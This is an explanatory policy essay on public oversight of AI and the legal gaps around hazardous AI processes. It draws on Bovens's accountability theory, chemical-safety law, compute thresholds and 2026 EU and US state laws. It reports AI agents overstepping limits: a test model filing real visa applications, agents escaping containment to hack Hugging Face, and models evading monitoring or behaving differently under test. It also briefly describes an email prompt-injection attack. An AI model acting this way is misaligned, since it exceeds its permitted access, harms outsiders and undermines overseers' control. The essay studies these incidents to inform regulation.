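# Public oversight of AI systems and the missing law on hazardous AI processes

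## What public oversight and accountability mean

Public oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that bodies answerable to the public, namely legislatures, regulators and courts, scrutinise AI systems and the organisations that build and use them. Much of their information comes from journalists, researchers and the people a system affects. These bodies can also act on what they find, for example by imposing a fine, overturning a decision or ordering a company to stop. Oversight covers both the largest AI models, whose own developers warn of catastrophic accidents, and the more ordinary software that helps banks, employers and welfare offices make decisions about individuals. It matters most for hazardous AI processes. These are activities in building, testing, running or using AI that can seriously harm people outside the organisation responsible, who usually had no say in the risk.

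### The systems and the parties

An AI model is a program that gets its behaviour from training, in which a computer adjusts the program's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit a set of examples. General-purpose models, which power chatbots, can write prose and code and analyse images. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a company's files, to carry out a task over many steps. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) describes an agent as an instruction that keeps running after the person who gave it has moved on, and says the agent stores the instruction but not its purpose. An algorithmic decision system is software that scores or sorts people, or recommends what to do about them. It may contain a trained model or just a points table.

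The developer builds the model or system, and the deployer, such as a hospital or bank, uses it in its own work. The EU's AI Act uses the term "provider" for roughly the same party as the developer. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or commissions one, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The affected person may be a loan applicant, or someone whose electricity fails because an AI agent disrupted the grid, and often has no contract with the developer or the deployer. The regulator is a public authority with legal powers over developers, deployers or both. In the EU, national market surveillance authorities share this role with the Commission's AI Office.

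One organisation can be both developer and deployer, as when a laboratory uses an unreleased model to work on its own code. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), internal use generates none of the user reports, independent tests and press coverage that a product on sale does, so regulators have no independent way to find out which systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them.

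### Accountability, step by step

Scholars of algorithmic accountability often start from a definition that Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, devised for the institutions of the European Union. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow meaning that an investigator could check against facts. He defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum may question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences.

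The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum is another specific party, such as a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. For AI, *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) lists developers, deployers, manufacturers and users as possible actors, and courts, supervisors and auditors as possible forums. Identifying the actor can be difficult. A wrongful refusal of credit may involve the company that trained a model, the firm that built a scoring product on it and the bank that chose the cut-off, and several people within each will have contributed. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Courts and regulators often deal with it by holding the organisation as a whole to account. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a named person to be responsible for every consequential decision, so that individual responsibility is not lost within a committee.

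The actor must also be obliged to give an account. An actor that is free to stay silent, or to say whatever it likes, does not meet the definition. Bovens accepts informal and even self-imposed obligations, so this requirement is looser than a legal duty. The actor must report what it did, what resulted and, particularly after a failure, its reasons.

The forum must be able to question both the actor's information and the actor's conduct. According to *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021), Bovens expects the actor to report regularly, while another theorist, Lindberg, lets the overseer demand an account at any time. An AI regulator probably needs both, since a scheduled report follows a form designed before the accident happened.

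Judging conduct requires a standard. Bovens does not list standards as a separate element of accountability, but *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications of language models, does. It requires five elements for an accountability relation: actor, forum, standards, process and implications. Standards matter for AI because experts disagree about how much testing is enough, and a company can defend almost any result as reasonable if no standard was set in advance.

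Scholars have argued over whether the last step, consequences, belongs in the definition. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens disagrees, because he thinks the possibility of sanctions, whether or not they are used, separates being held to account from "non-committal provision of information". He prefers "consequences" as a milder word than "sanctions", partly because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. The forum does not have to act alone. For example, an audit office can expose waste, parliament can then press the minister, and the minister can press the agency.

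The threat of a sanction also has to be believable. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the case of Credit Suisse. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had broad powers over the bank, used many of them and voiced concerns for years, but never used its strongest power. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

Accountability, as Bovens defines it, requires an actor to answer for what it has already done. This fits AI badly, because answering afterwards is little use against harm that nobody can undo. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask for control, by which they mean that identifiable people can detect a problem, challenge the decision and interrupt it "while intervention can still alter the outcome". Bovens treats control as a wider category than accountability, one that includes orders and laws that direct conduct beforehand. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Bovens counts a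 forum's power to veto a decision among the possible consequences for the actor, and observes that parliamentary committees can make ministers justify their positions before they leave for negotiations in Brussels. A regulator could similarly make a developer justify a training run before it starts. Oversight of irreversible hazards has to include some power to question or block decisions in advance, as well as the power to punish afterwards.

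### Human oversight, internal governance and outside scrutiny

The AI Act uses the phrase "human oversight" for something much narrower than public oversight. Under *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The requirement takes effect in December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and in August 2028 for another. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider either builds the necessary measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out.

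The person doing this work is typically a member of the deployer's staff, such as a caseworker who can overrule a risk score. The caseworker monitors the system's outputs, but someone with authority over the employer, such as a regulator, needs to examine whether the employer should have bought the system and whether it allows enough time to check each case. A regulator can also inspect the quality of human oversight.

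Internal governance means the boards, safety committees and audit departments through which a company supervises itself. *Accountability Capture* (2025) says that internal codes of conduct, like regulators' reporting requirements, can create a demand for accounts, and finds that any records can support accountability if they help someone give an account to a forum. Good internal governance thus produces evidence that a regulator can later use. But the company decides what to do about a bad finding, and often whether to disclose it. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board points out that the decisions of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are not public.

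The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post, is hard to classify. Its rulings on individual cases bind Meta, but its general recommendations do not. It now recruits its own members, but Meta is the only contributor to the trust that funds it. It is more independent than a committee of directors, but it has authority over Meta only because Meta agreed to it.

It is harder to say whether scrutiny by outsiders who cannot compel anything counts as accountability. Bovens accepts journalists as forums and a ruined reputation as a consequence. In his example, publicity following allegations of nepotism and corruption ruined the public image and career of the former European commissioner Edith Cresson. On that reading, a newspaper investigation of an AI company can amount to accountability. Public oversight requires more, because a company can refuse to be interviewed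 and wait for the bad press to pass.

The same limit applies to outside experts whom a laboratory invites to test its models. Rosenbacke and colleagues call them evaluators and contrast them with bank supervisors, who do not depend on the bank for their pay. Supervisors follow known steps from question to warning to order, and can finally freeze a product or block a dividend. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Outside experts still matter to oversight when a body with such powers takes up their findings.

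### Rules, standards and promises

An overseer's power to insist on anything depends on the kind of norm behind it. A binding rule is made under law, applies whether or not the regulated party agrees, and can be enforced by someone other than that party. A contract is also enforceable, but only against a company that chose to sign it.

Technical standards are usually optional. The EU regulation on standardisation (European Union, 2024) defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted for repeated or continuous application and "with which compliance is not compulsory". A legislature can give a standard legal weight by referring to it in legislation. Under the AI Act, for example, a provider that follows an officially listed harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is one accepted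 way to fulfil a duty that the Act imposes.

A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company can narrow or withdraw without breaking any rule made to hold it to that promise. The most prominent recent one is the White House accord of September 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the announcement included no enforcement mechanism. The promises have since become more specific. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* a deadline of 31 December for hiring external auditors, with January dates for control standards and board reviews. These deadlines make a broken promise easier to spot, but they give nobody new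 power to enforce it.

### Whose oversight, and on whose behalf

"Public" describes both the overseers and the people they act for. In a democracy, voters delegate power to a legislature, which delegates to ministers, who delegate to agencies, and each answers to whoever delegated power to them. A regulator is therefore a forum when it questions an AI company and an actor when the legislature questions it.

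Bovens's longer version of the argument, *Analysing and Assessing Public Accountability* (2006), gives "public" two further meanings: the account is open to everyone, and it concerns matters of public interest on which citizens will pass judgement. An account can be open in this sense even if some of it is kept secret. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a supervisor read a company's full decision record while the public reads a summary that gives a reason for anything left out.

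Bovens wrote mainly about government. He extended public accountability to private bodies that exercise public privileges or receive public funding, but an AI developer may do neither. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) fits AI better because it adds the public as a third party. The developer or operator is the actor, the regulator is the forum, and the public has its own claims, which it often has to press in court. On this view, a private company owes an account because it can harm people, whether or not it receives public funding. This still leaves a gap, because the people at risk may live in countries whose voters have no influence over the regulator.

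Who writes the rules also matters. Wong, in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, grants that self-regulation can be quicker and more inventive than legislation. But she worries that rules written around corporate goals may later become law without the procedures that oblige lawmakers to hear other views and answer to constituents.

The Just Security essay raises the opposite fear, that governments will abuse their oversight powers. It cites Gabon, which suspended Facebook and TikTok for reasons that included the spread of false information, and calls for a layer of accountability independent of both companies and states. The danger is real, but an independent board can bind a company only if the company consents or a law requires it, and only the state can pass that law. A more promising safeguard, which Bovens draws from constitutional thought, is to have courts and audit offices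 monitor the overseers.

### A board that reviews its own model

A hypothetical case shows how the definition applies. A company has finished a new model and wants its own engineers to start using it. A board committee spends a week on the test results, questions the research staff and insists on extra security work before approving the model's use. The company then publishes a four-page summary that describes the review and concludes that the model is acceptably safe.

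| Part of the relation | Research staff before the board | Company before the public |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation to give an account | Yes, as employees | None: the company chose to publish |
| Explanation of conduct | Full test results | Four pages of the company's choosing |
| Questioning | A week of it | Nobody can require an answer |
| Judgement against a standard | The board's own standard | Anyone may hold an opinion, with no agreed standard |
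| Consequences | Delay, extra work, dismissal | Bad publicity at most |

The accountability relation is complete inside the company, where the review usefully led to extra security work, but the public receives only a document. Bovens concluded that public reporting of this kind is not accountability in itself, because a debate follows only if a journalist, an interest group or "a lonely Internet activist" notices the report and prompts some forum, such as a parliamentary committee, to take it up. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) attributes a similar view to supporters of his framework, who hold that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for accountability. Moreover, the directors answer to shareholders, who may gain from an early launch that puts other people at risk.

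An outside auditor would improve oversight by adding an independent check. But if the company set the questions, paid the auditor and could shelve the findings, it would be little more accountable to the public than before.

Bringing the review under public oversight would require transparency, auditability, contestability and enforceable duties. Transparency would give the information to a stated audience, here the regulator and as far as possible everyone else, on terms the company does not set. Auditability would let an independent examiner check the committee's claims against a standard, which requires both adequate records and access to them. Contestability would give anyone harmed by the model's output a practical way to challenge the decision and have it corrected. The board's procedure gives that person no role. Enforceable duties would specify who must do what, to which standard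 and when, who enforces the duty, and what penalty or remedy follows a breach. Without such duties, the company could withdraw the other three at any time.

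## Which AI activities count as hazardous processes

A legislature has to decide which AI activities are hazardous processes before it can impose duties on them. The answer depends largely on whether it starts from the product a company sells, what a customer does with that product, or the work done before it is sold.

### Hazard, process, product and use

A hazard is a source of possible harm. Risk is the chance that the harm happens, usually weighed together with how bad it would be. The EU's Seveso III directive, which governs sites holding large amounts of dangerous substances, makes a similar distinction. It defines a hazard as an intrinsic property of a substance or situation that could do damage, and a risk as "the likelihood of a specific effect occurring within a specified period". A tank of chlorine is a hazard even if it never leaks, while the risk it poses depends on the valves,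 the staff and the distance to the nearest houses.

AI models can be hazards in the same sense. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that some have already found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. The risk such a model poses depends on who can run it, which tools it has and what barriers separate it from other people's computers.

A process is an activity, such as making or storing chlorine. A product is something a company supplies to others, and a use is what somebody does with it. Much technology law regulates products and uses, as does most of the EU's AI Act. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Act requires providers of the largest general-purpose models to assess risks that stem from development, but a company that never markets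 a model is generally not its provider.

A product law that applies only once there is a sale or a customer would not have covered a test at Anthropic that involved neither. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the company was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August 2026 it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised, so the incident did little harm.

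Legislators were often late to regulate new technologies long before AI. Black and Murray (2019), in *Regulating AI and Machine Learning*, trace how technologies move from concept to prototype to commercial development and then to market. Governments have tended to require a licence before a technology reaches the market if it needs a scarce or public resource, or carries a risk of "deep regret", such as loss of life. Otherwise, they have tended to act only after it reaches the market. Radio needed limited airwaves, and governments held an international conference on it within ten years of Marconi's 1896 demonstration. US regulation of the telephone, which needed only copper wire, took from the 1870s until 1910.

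Even a licence required before sale would have come too late for the visa forms, because the model was still being tested. Self-driving cars are a better precedent. Black and Murray observed that no state was permitting unregulated tests on public roads. But a car developer needs permission to use those roads, while an AI developer expects its tests to stay on its own computers. Outsiders have no obvious reason to step in until a test reaches beyond those computers.

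### Five classes of activity

Training creates the abilities that make a model dangerous, and it can also do harm directly. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model practises tasks and receives a reward signal for success, often while operating software tools. Suppose a developer rewards a model for breaking into simulated networks. The run produces a capable hacking system, and if someone has set up the simulation badly, the model may also break into a real network. In October 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, published practices for handling incidents during training, which Hoefer points out are voluntary.

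Testing dangerous abilities is a separate class because testers often remove the safeguards that customers would meet. They do this because they learn little about whether a model could carry out a hack if it refuses to try. Without those safeguards, safety depends almost entirely on containment. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026) found deep flaws in both the laboratories' security and the regulation around them. California officials said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in the state's frontier AI law, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments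 and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

Internal use of unreleased models is harder for outsiders to see. For example, a model may write the code for training its successor, and a fault that staff overlook could carry over into the next model. Anthropic reports in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building themselves. The company proposes measuring how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents involved, and where the computing power goes. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that the first of these cannot be determined from public test scores. California's law requires developers to report assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the California Legislature's text. The recommendations the Governor of California released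 in November 2026 would go further by giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input.

Releasing an agent gives access to people the developer has never met. For example, a stranger could send a message containing hidden instructions to an agent that manages email, causing it to forward its owner's private files. Every customer running the same agent has the same weakness at the same time. The developer can patch an agent hosted on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it up, are free to download.

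Decisions about people in welfare, policing and hiring also belong on the list, although they pose a different kind of danger. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme checked for overpayments by averaging welfare recipients' yearly income across fortnights. It then demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The calculation was simple, and the harm came from the number of people affected and the state's power to collect. A faulty hiring filter used by many employers could similarly reject the same applicants for job after job without anyone noticing.

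These classes are too broad to serve as legal definitions. They would cover a student training a small model on a laptop, which few people would want inspected. Chemical regulators have faced this problem for decades, since most workplaces contain something poisonous.

### How chemical safety law handles a process

The US Process Safety Management rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, dates from 1992 and protects workers from chemical disasters. A companion rule from the Environmental Protection Agency protects people nearby. The 1992 rule defines a process as "any activity involving a highly hazardous chemical", including storage and movement around the site. It applies whether or not the employer sells the chemical.

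Coverage starts at a listed quantity, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine or 10,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia. Seveso III sets two quantities for each substance (10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine), with heavier duties above the higher one. Operators cannot avoid the directive by staying just below several limits, because for substances with similar hazards it adds up each quantity as a fraction of its limit. A site is covered if the total is 1 or more, so one with 6 tonnes of chlorine (lower limit 10) and 30 tonnes of ammonia (lower limit 50) is covered, because 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

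Under the US rule, an employer must then carry out a hazard analysis. A team that includes someone with experience of the process examines what could go wrong, what has gone wrong before and what would happen if the controls failed. The team must revisit the analysis at least every five years. Under the management of change requirement, the employer must record the technical basis and safety effects of any change in chemicals, equipment or procedures before making it, unless it is a like-for-like replacement. The employer must begin an investigation within 48 hours of an incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release. It must also audit its own compliance at least every three years.

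The US rule does not require an outside auditor. Seveso III relies more on public inspectors, who by default visit higher-tier sites every year and other sites every three years. National authorities must also prohibit a site from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient.

Most of this has a recognisable counterpart in AI.

| Chemical safety | Counterpart in AI | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
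| Quantity trigger | Operations used in training, or money spent | Neither measures how harmful the model is |
| Hazard analysis | Written assessment before a large training run or a test without safeguards | Some abilities appear only after the run |
| Management of change | Review before adding tools, internet access or further training | Apparently minor changes can matter most |
| Incident investigation | Prompt inquiry into any escape, including harmless ones like the visa forms | The developer holds the logs and may not notice |
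| Periodic audit | Check of records and containment against the written plan | Three years spans several generations of models |

Management of change is probably the most useful of these to borrow. Giving an existing model an internet connection may add more risk than training a somewhat larger one, and a rule that covers only new models would miss that risk. The duty to investigate near misses would also suit AI, since a harmless escape during a test can reveal the same flaw in containment as one that does damage.

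The comparison with chemicals is weakest on measurement. Toxicologists can measure how poisonous chlorine is, and its toxicity is the same everywhere. AI researchers have no agreed unit for how hazardous a model is. The number of operations in a training run measures only the amount of computation, and the resulting model may be highly skilled at hacking or fail to do anything useful.

A model's behaviour also changes with its surroundings. The same model may answer homework questions in one setting and break into a server in another, where it has a command line, an internet connection and a goal. It may even behave differently when its input resembles a test, so a good laboratory result is weaker evidence of safety than a good reading on a pressure gauge. Chemicals pose a milder version of this problem, because some become dangerous only when heated or mixed. In 2002 the US Chemical Safety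 Board reviewed 167 serious accidents with reactive chemicals and found that more than half involved substances not covered by the federal process safety rules. Fixed lists cover such hazards poorly, and nearly all AI hazards depend on conditions in this way.

Another difference from chlorine is that a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the originals in place, so that the hazard also exists at a site no regulator has listed. These differences are reasons not to copy the chemical rules wholesale. But they strengthen the case for regulating the process, because the danger comes from the combination of model, tools, permissions and safeguards, and an examiner who looks only at the model will miss it.

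### What should bring an activity under the law

Legislators mostly decide which frontier AI models to regulate by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, although the Commission can also designate smaller models. California's frontier law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

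The FRONTIER Act, a US federal bill, sorts AI developers into three tiers by computation, revenue and spending, with more duties at each tier. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It is a "large" frontier developer if it also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. For "very large" developers, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

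Spending is a reasonable guide to which companies can do the most dangerous work, and accountants already track it, but it goes out of date quickly as a guide. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). Some of that presumably paid for serving customers, which may not count as development. Even so, a leading laboratory can now spend in a few months roughly the amount that the bill's top tier sets for three years. The larger problem is that the bill's spending tests apply only to companies that have already crossed the computation threshold. A company could spend $20 billion on models that each stay below 10^26 operations and remain outside the bill. Seveso III's adding-up rule covers this sort of arrangement, but the bill,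 as summarised, has no equivalent.

A capability trigger would depend on what a model can do, which is much closer to the hazard, but choosing the test is difficult. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had better loss than its o3 model, yet scored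 137 to o3's 149.

Kaplan would combine tests of the finished model's abilities with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much of the development work AI is doing. Kaplan would also place independent evaluators inside the laboratories. This seems sensible, but most of the results are available only after the training run and come from the developer's own machines. A company also has some reason not to test thoroughly if finding certain abilities would trigger regulation.

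A use trigger classifies a system by its purpose, regardless of how it was built. The AI Act's high-risk list works this way and includes systems for hiring, policing and access to public benefits. Only a trigger of this kind has much chance of covering something like Robodebt, which required almost no computation. Even then, plain averaging like Robodebt's might fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI excludes simple rules written entirely by people. A use trigger also does little about training, testing or internal research, where the eventual use may not be settled yet.

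### What a 10^26 trigger misses

A common rule of thumb puts the operations in the main stage of training at six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

This hypothetical model is far above the EU's line and 4 per cent below California's.

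Real models fall in this range or below it. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. This matters because both California's law and the FRONTIER bill count at least some later training towards the total. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in the same thread, guesses that several of the Opus models are below that threshold and that Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models are above it.

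If that guess is right, Anthropic would still be a frontier developer under the FRONTIER bill, because one frontier model is enough to qualify. But the bill's transparency reports and emergency orders apply only to frontier models, so the government could not use the emergency power on a dangerous model below the threshold, even one from a company it already supervised. A competitor that had only ever trained efficient models would have no duties under the bill.

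The gap also widens over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which compares models across different tests on a common scale, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a figure Nesov tentatively suggests for one of the Fable models. At that rate, a developer could reproduce the ability with less than California's threshold of 10^26 operations after about seven months, and less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 23 months. The rate is uncertain and may differ between, say, hacking and biology, but even if efficiency only tripled each year, the ability would fall below California's threshold after about a year and the EU's after a little over three.

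### The case for counting operations, and its limits

Computation still has advantages that no other trigger matches. A developer can calculate it before a training run begins, when a regulator could still ask for better security or a delay. If 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips each ran at a realistic 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, they would need about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost roughly $140 million. A project of that size leaves contracts, invoices and electricity records that an outsider can easily check, and the threshold exempts universities and small firms without anyone having to test their models. Epoch AI, a research group, calls training compute a useful proxy for capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) supports using compute, but advises regulators to update the thresholds and add other metrics.

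A fixed threshold becomes outdated in two opposite ways, which complicates updating it. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold covers more models that are no longer remarkable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. Reviewing so many routine models could overwhelm a regulator, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Meanwhile, better algorithms let smaller runs reach abilities that used to need larger ones, which is a reason to lower it. The FRONTIER bill lets its regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to make any reduction.

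Kaplan's disclosure led backslashN to worry about international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much computation the most dangerous abilities need, and that a threshold will keep catching them for a while if they still take very large runs. This is a fair point about the first developer to reach a new ability, but it is less reassuring about developers who reach it later.

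A computation threshold works best as an early filter for large training runs, provided that the regulator can also designate a smaller model based on evidence of what it can do. A test based on a company's overall spending, not on any single run, would cover companies with many efficient models. For decisions about people, the duty needs to be triggered by using AI to make them. For testing and internal use, it makes more sense to attach the duty to the activity, such as turning off the safeguards on a model that can find software flaws and running it where it might reach the internet. The developer knows when it is about to do that, however little the model cost to train. A regulator could not detect it from electricity use and would have to rely on the developer's records.

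## What binding law required in 2026, tested on the Hugging Face attack

By December 2026 the EU and California had laws in force on the most powerful AI models. New York and Illinois had passed similar laws that would take effect on 1 January 2027. China regulated AI services offered to its public, while the UK and the US federal government had no general AI statute. Lawmakers have delayed the start of several of these laws' best-known duties.

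| Jurisdiction | Main duties | Reporting of incidents | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation; for models with systemic risk, also testing, risk reduction and security | Serious incidents, to the AI Office without undue delay | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| EU: AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, records, human oversight | Serious incidents, to national authorities | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
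| California: SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; send the state summaries of internal-use risk | Four kinds of critical safety incident, within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Similar to California's, plus a yearly outside audit | California's four kinds, within 72 hours | 1 January 2027, with framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
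| China: Interim Measures on generative AI | Security assessment and registration for some public services | General cybersecurity rules | 15 August 2023 |
| UK | No general AI statute | Data protection and sector rules | Not applicable |
| US federal law | No general AI statute | No general duty on AI developers | Not applicable |

### What the EU requires, and from when

The AI Act treats general-purpose models separately from the products that companies build on them. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on it and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, including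 one based outside the EU.

The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Union's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* excludes Article 101, which covers fines for those providers, from that start date, so the Commission's AI Office could not fine anyone for a breach in the first year. Since 2 August 2026, a fine can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under the transitional rule in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

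The rules for high-risk systems matter most to people facing decisions about jobs or benefits. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the "Digital Omnibus", postponed them in July 2026, days before many would have started. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, education and essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The preamble cites late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities as reasons for the delay.

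The Commission had wanted the countdown to compliance to start only once it had confirmed that the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council of member states rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Fixed dates are better for oversight because nobody can delay the law by writing the standards slowly.

Even after those dates, most systems already on the market stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A welfare office that buys a scoring system in November 2027 could use it unchanged for more than two and a half years before the high-risk rules apply to it. AI components of some of the EU's own large databases have until the end of 2030 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026).

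The Omnibus also added a ban to the Act, effective from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. With some exceptions, it gives the AI Office sole charge of AI systems developed by the same company as their underlying model, which include many commercial agents. The Office can inspect premises, demand information and impose a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on a company that refuses. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion a year, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day.

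### California's law and the two that followed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on large frontier developers. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how they protect unreleased models from theft, respond to incidents and manage the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of their internal-use risk assessments, by default every three months, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

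The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large ones.

SB 53 was a compromise after Governor Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A California Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and describes its approach as very light-touch. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened SB 53.

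New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that its broad obligations lacked "adequate specificity". Amendments she and legislators had agreed on brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as Davis Polk reports. One remaining difference is the deadline for reporting incidents, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives as 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. The attorney general enforces the Act, and IRMI notes that private parties cannot sue under it.

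The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, repeats much of California's text word for word but adds a yearly audit by an outside firm. The developer may pay the auditor but cannot make the payment depend on the result. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Governor Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), but the framework and audit duties start a year later.

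### Washington, London and Beijing

US federal policy has at times targeted the states' AI laws more than the hazards. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). He signed another AI order in June 2026. An executive order directs federal agencies. It cannot repeal a state law, and it can impose duties on companies only where the president already has the legal power to do so, usually from Congress. SB 53 therefore remained binding after the December order, although a successful court challenge or a new federal statute could displace it.

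Under SB 53, the state can let developers follow federal reporting standards instead of its own if a federal law, regulation or guidance document sets standards at least as strict. Illinois has a similar clause, but there the federal text must also require independent audits. These clauses weaken the complaint that state laws force companies to file the same report many times, at least for incidents. But Congress had not passed a reporting law by December 2026, and the FRONTIER Act was still a bill.

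The UK relies on existing regulators and laws, such as data protection law. Its AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' agreement and has no statutory power to stop a test or a release. No general AI statute would apply to a London company that trained a dangerous model and kept it for internal use.

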